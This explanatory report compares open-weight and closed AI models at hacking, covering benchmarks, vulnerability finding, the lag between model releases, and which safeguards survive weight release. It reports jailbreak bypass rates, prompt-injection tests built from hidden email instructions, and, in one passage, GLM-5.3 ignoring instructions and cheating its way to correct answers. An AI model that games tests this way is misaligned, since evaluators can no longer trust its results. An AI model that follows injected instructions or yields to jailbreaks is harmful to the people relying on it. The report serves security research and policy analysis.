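When the open-weight models reported a flaw, they were usually right, but even Kimi K3 missed three quarters of the flaws. GLM-5.3 did slightly worse than the model it replaced. Semgrep thought this might be chance and planned repeat runs to check. The table also shows that the closed GPT-5.6 Luna found more than twice as many flaws as GLM-5.3, at about half the cost per flaw, so open models are not always the cheaper choice.

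The software around a model can matter more than the choice of model. This software, which programmers call a harness, selects the files the model receives, gives it tools and checks its answers. In June, GPT-5.5 scored 61% in Semgrep's harness, which first lists the places where a web application accepts requests and then directs the model to examine them. The same model scored 20% in an ordinary coding tool. Semgrep sells this product, so it had a reason to show the harness at its best, and it did not report results for an open-weight model in that harness.

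Niels Provos independently reached a similar conclusion. *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* argues that finding unknown flaws is a problem of orchestration, meaning how the harness directs the model's work, and doesn't require a restricted model like Mythos Preview. However, Provos used commercial models. Hadrian, an Amsterdam security company, has published OpenHack, a free set of bug-finding agents for use with widely available models. Techzine reports that Hadrian found hundreds of issues in open-source applications within hours, including some in applications that the Dutch government uses.

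Cloudflare tested the argument with Mythos Preview, which it could use as a member of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted defenders. Cloudflare ran other leading models in the same harness, and they caught a fair number of the same bugs. They fell short at combining several minor bugs into one serious attack, but a defender can fix the bugs without building the attack. Proof that a bug is exploitable mostly helps defenders decide which bugs to fix first.

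The largest public claim for an open-weight family comes from its developer, Z.ai. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, Z.ai opened a public ledger of flaws that its models had found, including some in the Linux kernel. When Cornelißen read the ledger four days later, it listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai had published the details of 53 and was keeping the rest secret. That is the responsible way to handle unfixed flaws, but it means outsiders can examine only about 2% of the findings.

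Reports of the ledger also disagree on how serious the flaws are. Cornelißen counted 1,097 as critical or high, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) also put more than 1,000 in those categories, but SC Magazine UK called the 1,097 medium to high. Outside checks can change such counts. Anthropic asked six independent security firms to assess 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The firms found that 1,587 were real, but confirmed only 1,094 as high or critical. Z.ai's figures might shrink by more or less than that. Z.ai's own staff also found the flaws before the weights were public, so the findings don't show what an ordinary person who downloaded the model could find.

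### From a finding to a fix

In August, Semgrep paid 15 cents for each real flaw that GLM-5.3 found and 44 cents for each one that Opus 5 found. The lower price alone doesn't make GLM-5.3 the better choice for defenders, because paying someone to read every report, confirm the flaw and repair it costs far more than either model.

Suppose an application contains 100 flaws of this kind, and an engineer who costs 100 dollars an hour needs an hour to check each report. At the rates Semgrep measured, Opus 5 would produce about 79 reports for 26 dollars, and 59 of them would be real. GLM-5.3 would produce 17 reports for 2 dollars, and 14 would be real. Checking the reports adds about 7,900 dollars for Opus 5 and 1,700 for GLM-5.3, which brings the cost of each confirmed flaw to about 135 dollars with Opus 5 and 123 dollars with GLM-5.3. Nearly all of that is the engineer's time. GLM-5.3 is slightly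 cheaper per confirmed flaw because a smaller share of its reports are false alarms, and its low price has almost no effect. If each repair takes another four hours, the totals rise to 535 and 523 dollars. GLM-5.3 would also miss 86 of the 100 flaws, compared with 41 for Opus 5.

A defender could run a cheap model ten times and, because its results vary from run to run, collect flaws that any single run would have missed. Every run also brings new false alarms for an engineer to check. Whether repetition is worthwhile depends on how much the missed flaws differ between runs, and Semgrep hasn't published that.

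Repair is slower still when the finder doesn't own the code. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of flaws in open-source software that its models found and people reviewed before reporting. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects to maintainers and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. A similar AI-driven effort by the security firm Trail of Bits had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, and another 213 fixes were waiting. Reports far outnumber known fixes in both efforts, though the figures aren't strictly comparable, since some of the Trail of Bits reports may be wrong and Anthropic may not hear of every fix.

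Another model, open or closed, that finds flaws in other people's code makes this queue longer. A company that searches its own code can skip much of the queue, because the same people can confirm a flaw, change the program and install the new version. A local model helps most in this case, provided the company's engineers have time to act on the results. A small volunteer project would gain more from help with writing and testing repairs than from further reports.

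### Trusted access to closed models

Developers of closed models offer defenders an alternative called trusted access. Once a company has checked who the users are, it can let them send material that its filters would otherwise block, while still watching for misuse. In principle, this solves the problem Hugging Face ran into. Anthropic provides trusted access through Project Glasswing and the wider programme that followed in October 2026, and OpenAI provides it through Trusted Access for Cyber.

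The programmes also help people who never join, since Anthropic can scan a project and send a report to a maintainer who has no access to Mythos Preview. Z.ai offers something similar under its slogan of an "open shield". According to Axios, open-source maintainers can have one of Z.ai's GLM models scan their code. A company could run such a service without publishing any weights, although Z.ai presents it as a benefit of openness.

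But these scans cover mainly software whose code is public. Anthropic and Z.ai can't search a hospital's private booking system unless the hospital gives them the code. A hospital that isn't in a trusted access programme can use either an ordinary closed model, which may refuse to help, or an open-weight one.

Hugging Face was outside OpenAI's programme in July, although it had security staff capable of containing the attack. OpenAI later added it to the programme and invited other defenders to apply. That widens access for approved users but doesn't change what the standard models refuse. An organisation that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night can't wait for approval. Lee therefore advises defenders to choose and test an open-weight model before they need one, and doesn't consider a process for requesting exceptions a substitute. Hugging Face gives the same advice but adds that its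 experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Early approval would have prevented many of the refusals, but the attack log would still have gone to another company's servers, and a developer can later withdraw its approval. The developer of a closed model could keep a customer's data private by installing a copy of the model on the customer's machines under contract, at the risk that someone steals the copy. The customer would still need the developer's permission to keep using the model.

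The benefits of open models to defenders have limits, however. Refusals obstruct some kinds of work much more than others. Semgrep's reports mention no refusals when it asked closed models to find missing checks in code, and the best of those models found far more than any open-weight one did. The refusals at Hugging Face involved real attack commands, which are harder to tell apart from an attacker's own material. Running a large model also takes money and skilled staff. Hugging Face already had both, but a small clinic would probably have to rent GLM-5.2 from a host, and would lose the privacy of a local copy. Attackers can also download the same models. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* reported warnings from security specialists that open models would be able to repeat the July attack within months.

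The breach is also better evidence for the value of GLM-5.2 than for the value of the next release. Anyone who has saved a copy of GLM-5.2 can keep using it to read attack logs, even if Z.ai never publishes another model. A stronger successor would need to add enough for defenders to justify what it adds for attackers. Reading an attack log takes different skills from carrying out an attack. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. If that model can still analyse a log like Hugging Face's, developers may be able to give defenders much of what they needed in July without making attackers more capable. If it can't, it will be hard to help defenders this way without also helping attackers.

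## How capable open-weight models are at hacking, and how far they trail closed ones

By the autumn of 2026, the strongest open-weight models could turn some known software flaws into complete exploits on their own, and could occasionally carry out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. The best closed models did both more reliably. By most estimates, the first open-weight model to match a closed one is released four to seven months after it. The estimated lag depends heavily on the test, and a few months can mean a large difference in ability.

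### What the tests ask a model to do

The simplest tests are narrow tasks that require one skill, such as breaking a weak cipher or working out what a compiled program does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. As it explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest suit someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest require at least ten years in the field. Narrow tasks are easy to score because the model either solves them or fails, but they can't show whether it can combine its skills in a long attack.

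Exploit-building benchmarks measure how much a model can do with a flaw that someone has already found. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say their main concern about Mythos Preview was its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and join those into a complete attack.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes the scoring in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repaired it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn 16 flags, starting with those for reaching the flawed code and crashing the program. It earns later flags for reading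 and changing the program's memory at will, then for controlling which instructions the program runs next. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

CAISI reports the percentage of flags a model captures. A model that captured four of the 16 flags on every flaw would score 25% without building a complete exploit. Other testers count only complete exploits, so one model can have very different scores on the same benchmark.

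Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones", which AISI uses, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must plan and perform every step itself. It can use at most 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Testers report how many steps it completes on average and how often it finishes the attack.

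### How testers turn scores into months

Testers measure the lag by finding the closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counting the months between the two releases. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The model is four months behind if it matches Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, and nearly seven months behind if it matches only Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

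Testers who use several benchmarks first have to combine them. CAISI adapts item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and the difference between the two determines the model's chance of success. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds by ten, which amounts to

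odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A model 400 points stronger has about a 91% chance. CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and draws a trend line through the leading US models. An open model's lag is its horizontal distance from that line.

A lag measured this way is the age of the closed models that an open model has matched. It doesn't predict when open models will match today's best closed model, because progress comes in jumps.

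### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of the lag. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The lag was longer on "The Last Ones", where AISI averaged ten runs per model. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, getting only as far as Opus 4.5. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or could not sustain such a long plan. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

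Across both kinds of test, AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would repeat those jumps.

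AISI also compared costs, using the prices that the developers advertise:

| What the model did | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on a cyber range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| The same | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| The same | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

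One range run with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra runs help an attacker only if some of them get past the point where the model usually stops. On "The Last Ones", V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been among the most capable at hacking. The narrow tasks give a better estimate of the savings because both models solved them every time.

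CAISI used different tests and also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to make sure its set-up wasn't holding the model back. GLM-5.2 was still well behind the best closed models of the day:

| Model | ExploitBench flags | Capture-the-flag challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
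| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve hidden text. GLM-5.2 solved about 60% as many of these challenges as Mythos Preview, but captured only 37% as many flags on ExploitBench, which tests building exploits.

CAISI and AISI assessed Kimi K3 together and published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Its improvement was in the earlier stages of an exploit. It didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20.

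On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 in "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts and reached around step 15 on average in the other nine. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones", the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

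A model that succeeds once in ten attempts may be enough for an attacker who can try ten networks, but an attacker who wants to get into a particular hospital needs a more reliable model, because every failure risks discovery.

### GLM-5.3 learns to finish exploits

Three weeks after the joint assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a much stronger model that followed GLM-5.2 by about two months. KrASIA reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The two share a base model, and Z.ai's download page attributes every gain to post-training, the later stage of training.

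By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of identifying and confirming flaws (84.5% to 83.8%), but far lower on ExploitBench (54.4% to 78.0%). Baptista and Chen reported these figures for Reuters.

A high CyberGym score doesn't mean that a model discovers new flaws at a similar rate. Cornelißen points out that the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model finds vulnerabilities. The paper that introduced CyberGym reports 759 crashes, but people who checked them by hand confirmed only nine zero-days.

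*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that CAISI, in an assessment published on 17 September, called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best US models. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, against 100% for the best US result. On ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face, it scored 9.4% against 44.4%.

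Anthropic published a more alarming comparison twelve days later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" outside the company's restricted programme. According to Vonk's summary of the results, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a second benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero there.

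The differences between 50 and 56 successes and between 4% and 6% are small enough to be due to chance, so these results don't show which of the two models is better. The improvement over GLM-5.2 is less likely to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 failed all 100 tasks, which would happen less than 2% of the time if it also had a 4% chance of success on each. Fasano and colleagues took the change as evidence that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold, which fits with Kimi K3's failure to complete any ExploitBench exploit two months earlier. Still, only about 12% of attempts succeeded.

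Anthropic's researchers also used the model for realistic work. One of them directed GLM-5.3 at a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it, Vonk reports. It found several previously unknown bugs in the browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maker. In another session, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome bug into a working chain of exploits after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. The computing would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These are single demonstrations by expert researchers, so they show that the models can do this work but not how often they succeed.

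The security firm Irregular has since run GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it got some answers right by cheating. Testers therefore need to check how a model reached an answer before counting it as a success. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

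Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer still. Constantin reported that the model's score on one hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81% after Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data. Even the lower score was far above its predecessor's 33%. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 3 December, but that index doesn't measure how far the model trails closed ones at hacking.

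### Why the estimates range from four months to seven

In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than CAISI had. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the model scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Main tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 |
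| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Exploit-building and capture-the-flag | About 4 |
| CAISI, as reported by Vonk | GLM-5.3 | Combined measure | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, from Barry | GLM-5.3 | About fifteen benchmarks, mostly exploit-building | 6–7 |

The choice of tests explains part of the spread. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and nearly seven behind on its long ones. Epoch AI built its index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, where open models have been weak. Across all abilities, not just hacking, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of only four months since January 2026.

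The uneven pace of closed models probably also affects estimates of the lag. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. If GLM-5.3 scores just above Mythos Preview on an index, it is a little under five months behind. If it scores just below, the latest closed models it has matched may be from February, making the lag more than six months. Two testers could therefore almost agree on how good GLM-5.3 is and still differ by two months on its lag. A smooth trend line like CAISI's reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

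The choice of closed model also explains why Anthropic's results sound more alarming than CAISI's. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had announced nearly five months earlier and found them about equal. CAISI compared it with the best US results of September and found a wide gap. Both can be right, since a model that has just caught up with April's best is about four months behind. A reader who sees only one comparison could miss either that open models still trailed the best closed ones or that they had reached a level Anthropic once considered too dangerous for general release.

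The two organisations also scored attempts differently. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted complete exploits as a share of all attempts. A model with a 12% chance of completing an exploit on each independent attempt has a 32% chance of succeeding at least once in three. A difference in scoring also makes it risky to compare GLM-5.3's 61.1% in September with the 57.2% CAISI gave Mythos Preview in July, because the July figure was the share of flags captured across all environments.

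Testers can also raise a model's score by putting more effort into drawing out its abilities. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that measured the hacking tasks models could handle by how many hours they would take a human. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. Lyptus found that the length of tasks models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the larger token allowance was worth about ten months of progress, more than any of the lags in the table.

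Lyptus also found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. Since that equals the doubling time, the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones could.

Putting more effort into testing some models than others would therefore badly distort a comparison. AISI gave all its models the same token limits but did not look for settings that would suit the open ones, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI tested closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. This measures what the models can do, but most attackers can't get them without those safeguards.

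Every estimate of the lag also depends on what counts as a release. Mythos Preview was publicly announced but not generally released. Leaving out restricted models like this one can only shorten the measured lag, because it can only make closed models appear to reach a given level later. Closed developers also have working models before they announce them, so their best model may be further ahead than any public comparison shows. Open-weight developers have unannounced models too. For GLM-5.3, the lag is half a month shorter if it is measured to Z.ai's announcement rather than to the release of the weights.

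A lag of four to seven months is therefore a fair summary of the published measurements for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but the difference between four and seven is little evidence that one open model is better than another. Comparing results from one tester that has kept its methods the same is a safer way to follow a trend. AISI did this when it found that the lag had narrowed since 2025.

### What the scores leave out

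"The Last Ones" is easier than a real network. UK AISI / CAISI note that it has no active defenders or defensive tools, and that a model loses nothing by doing things that would set off an alarm. Its designers also made sure that a path to the end exists. In a company with a security team, a model that tries hundreds of easily detected commands might lose its access at step 5, even if it has the skill to finish. Exploit benchmarks also make the attacker's job easier. ExploitBench supplies both the flaw and its patch, while someone attacking a hospital would first have to discover which software it runs and which flaws remain unfixed.

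The tests can also underestimate the danger, because they measure models working alone, and a person could help when the model gets stuck. If GLM-5.2 stops at step 11 because it has misread a password file, a moderately skilled intruder might correct the mistake in a minute and let it continue.

A controlled trial could measure this uplift. Researchers would randomly assign people of similar skill to use either an open-weight model or only ordinary tools and internet searches, and give everyone the same targets on a cyber range. A third group could use a closed model with its safeguards on, which would show what the open weights add to what attackers can already get. None of the assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 described here includes such a trial. In Anthropic's browser session, a researcher worked with a model, but there was no comparison with what the same researcher could have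 done in a day without it.

Such a trial could show smaller or larger gains than the benchmarks suggest. Experts might gain only speed, and beginners might not recognise when the model had gone wrong. But Joshua Saxe gives a reason to expect larger gains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that a privately run model could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. One person could manage several hacking agents, checking on them occasionally as they broke into networks and spread through them. If Saxe is right, an open model well behind the best closed ones could still help criminals a great deal, and its exploit-building score would measure only part of that help.

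## Which safeguards survive when the weights are public

A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards that training built into its weights. The main one is its tendency to refuse harmful requests, which often fails. Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers and have no effect on a copy running elsewhere. Closed models' safeguards also fail, sometimes with little effort from an attacker, but their developers can detect and fix the failures. A developer who publishes weights has to do most of the protective work beforehand, by limiting what the model learns, testing the most dangerous version others could make from it, or delaying the release.

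### What comes with the file and what stays behind

| Safeguard | Where it works | On a copy that someone runs privately |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Present at first, but the user can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | On the provider's servers | Gone, unless the user installs new ones |
| Logging and monitoring | On the provider's servers | Gone |
| Identity checks and account bans | At sign-up and login | Gone |
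| Correcting or withdrawing the model | On the provider's servers | Impossible for existing copies |
| Skills left out of training | In the weights | Still missing until someone trains the model further or supplies the information |

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 both kinds of safeguards: systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the download. Axios reported that when Z.ai announced the model, it acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

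Other companies can restore some of the missing layers. A host that rents out an open-weight model can filter and log what its customers do, and a site that distributes weights can check who downloads them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe these as the main controls left after a release, but they note that people upload altered copies, which don't reliably keep the original restrictions. Users can also install their own filters, such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral that screens text and images against written rules. Such a filter can help a school protect its pupils, but an attacker won't install it.

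Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless data was enough to weaken a model's safety training. A clinic that adapts a model to its own records could therefore end up with one that refuses less.

Safeguards that protect the user survive better than refusals. A refusal restrains the person running the model, who can remove it. But a bank that lets a model read its email has good reason to keep the model's protection against hidden instructions, such as a message telling it to send files to a stranger. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks of this type, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none hijacked the model. When CAISI's software kept refining its attacks, they succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against closed US models.

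### How often refusals fail

Whether a model refuses depends a great deal on how the request is worded, and an attacker can leave out the malicious purpose. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals. CAISI also gave it ten exploit-building tasks with no openly malicious framing, each allowing up to 300 turns, and it never refused.

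SaferAI, a nonprofit, found something similar. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. Such strict refusals would hinder many attackers, but they would also have hindered Hugging Face in July.

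CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on misuse because it tested GLM-5.2 only by prompting and did not modify the weights. Even with prompting alone, compliance rates for the same model can vary widely. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers tried to bypass its safeguards. The lower rate is some evidence of how the model would respond to careless or impulsive users, but almost no evidence of how it would respond to determined ones.

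Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison may overstate Claude's advantage, because Anthropic was testing a competitor's model with attacks it chose, and it has probably hardened Claude against the ones its staff know about. The weakness in GLM-5.3 is easier to believe because others have seen signs of it. Pogorelec reports that the released version refused none of the tasks in Irregular's 13 attack scenarios.

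Because of these failures, capability scores overstate the practical advantage that closed models give most attackers over Kimi K3. The closed models that beat it at building exploits did so with their safeguards off, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes. Ordinary customers get those models with safeguards on, while anyone who runs Kimi K3 privately can use its full capabilities. The size of the overstatement depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work.

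Some closed models have weak safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the safety organisation FAR.AI tested four closed models under identical conditions to measure what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under 300 US dollars per model, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, in the two weaker models. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that developers already use, which suggests that xAI and Google could have done better with known methods.

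Developers of closed models can at least fix such a failure for every customer, if they learn of it and choose to act. Anthropic invites security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that handles reports of security flaws.

### Whether logging deters attackers

A closed model whose refusals fail may still deter criminals, because the provider keeps a record of what they do. Saxe argues that this record mattered more than refusals. Before GLM-5.2, an attacker could open fake accounts and coax a closed model into helping, but if anyone later discovered the operation, the logs would expose its methods, goals and targets. He thinks this risk of exposure helped limit criminals' use of AI agents, and that GLM-5.2 removed the risk because a gang can run the model on eight high-end graphics processors in a warehouse.

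Saxe offers no data for the claim. Logging could catch attackers who use closed models, or it could discourage others from trying. Anthropic detected a 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude, which is evidence that logging catches some attackers. The campaign is also slight evidence against the discouraging effect, since the people behind it must have known that a company could read their requests.

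A reader commenting on Saxe's essay was surprised that attackers had not taken to DeepSeek V4, which was already capable and free to download, as they had to Claude Code. The reader guessed that large models are hard to run, and that renting one from a host means being monitored again. If that is right, logging deters some attackers, but the cost and difficulty of running a large model also deter them.

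*GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports Nathan Lambert's observation on 6 October that, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is some evidence against the more alarming predictions, but it isn't conclusive. When someone runs a model privately, no provider has a record of its use, so investigators may be unable to tell whether an intruder used a model, or which one. If Saxe is right, attacks with open models should be hard to see.

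Prices on criminal markets would be a better test. If sellers offered GLM-5.2 through both ordinary hosts and hosts that promised to keep no logs, the model's skills and trained refusals would be the same in both cases, so any extra that criminals paid for the no-log hosts would mostly reflect how much they value secrecy. Investigators could also record which models left traces on seized computers and check whether the mix changed after June 2026. A shift from closed models to open ones would fit Saxe's account, though lower prices or fewer refusals could also explain it.

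Saxe predicts a black market in access to open models, like the existing markets in stolen passwords and malicious software. If strong open models stay available for another year and no such market appears, fear of having their activity logged was probably not what held criminals back.

### Leaving hacking out of the training data

Developers can try to prevent a model from learning a dangerous skill in the first place. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences for open-weight models. They cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted later harmful fine-tuning far better than models that developers had tried to fix after training. In these studies, filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

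Moonshot's results with Kimi K3.1 Pro were more modest. Filtering cut the model's hacking score from 90.5% to 81%. That roughly doubled the share of tasks it failed, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over the older model's 33%. The filtering is still the main protection left in the model file, because K3.1 Pro's refusals can fail almost every time.

Hacking is hard to filter out of training data because much of it is ordinary programming and patient reasoning. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding flaws, and that the model's score for exploiting them also more than doubled, which Z.ai had not intended. Thinking Machines hopes to use filtering mainly for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, and calls even that an open research question. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers don't yet know which training material produces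 which abilities. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it gets later. An agent that never saw a guide to attacking a certain database during training can still read one on the web.

K3.1 Pro seems to have lost little general ability, since it led the open-weight models on a broad index in early December. Whether it became less useful to defenders is harder to judge, because a single hacking score can't show whether it also got worse at reviewing code or reading attack logs.

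### Testing the worst version before release

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained gpt-oss, as a capable attacker might, to be as good as they could make it at hacking and biological misuse, then compared it with other open and closed models. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered to customers.

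Thinking Machines ran its own fine-tuning study on the Inkling models in 2026. It also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or how easily it can be customised, would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. Thinking Machines doesn't think being less capable than the leading models is enough to justify releasing a model, because a less capable model can still add to the danger.

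Both companies then published their weights, with better evidence than ordinary tests could have given them. The tests they ran don't protect anyone by themselves, because they don't change the published model. They also require expert staff and computing power, and the developer temporarily has a deliberately dangerous model on its own machines.

The result depends on how hard the testers try. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score just by training it further to make GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another team with enough money and skill could have attempted the same. A tester who only removed GLM-5.2's refusals in June would have reported less than half the exploit-building ability that Z.ai had reached by August.

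Few criminal groups could match Z.ai's training, but Tse and colleagues warn that they may not have to. A professional team can alter a model once and publish the result, which people with no such skills can then download.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

As well as testing GLM-5.3, Z.ai released it in stages. It gave access first to vetted partners, then to more users through its own service, and published the weights last. KrASIA reports that only partners and verified users could initially use the most sensitive hacking functions.

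The delay gave those partners a head start and Z.ai some time to strengthen the model's refusals. Anthropic's and Irregular's results, which both came after the weights were released, show little effect from that work on the downloadable version. Irregular's scenarios may not have sounded malicious enough to trigger a refusal, but a real attacker would also word requests to avoid one.

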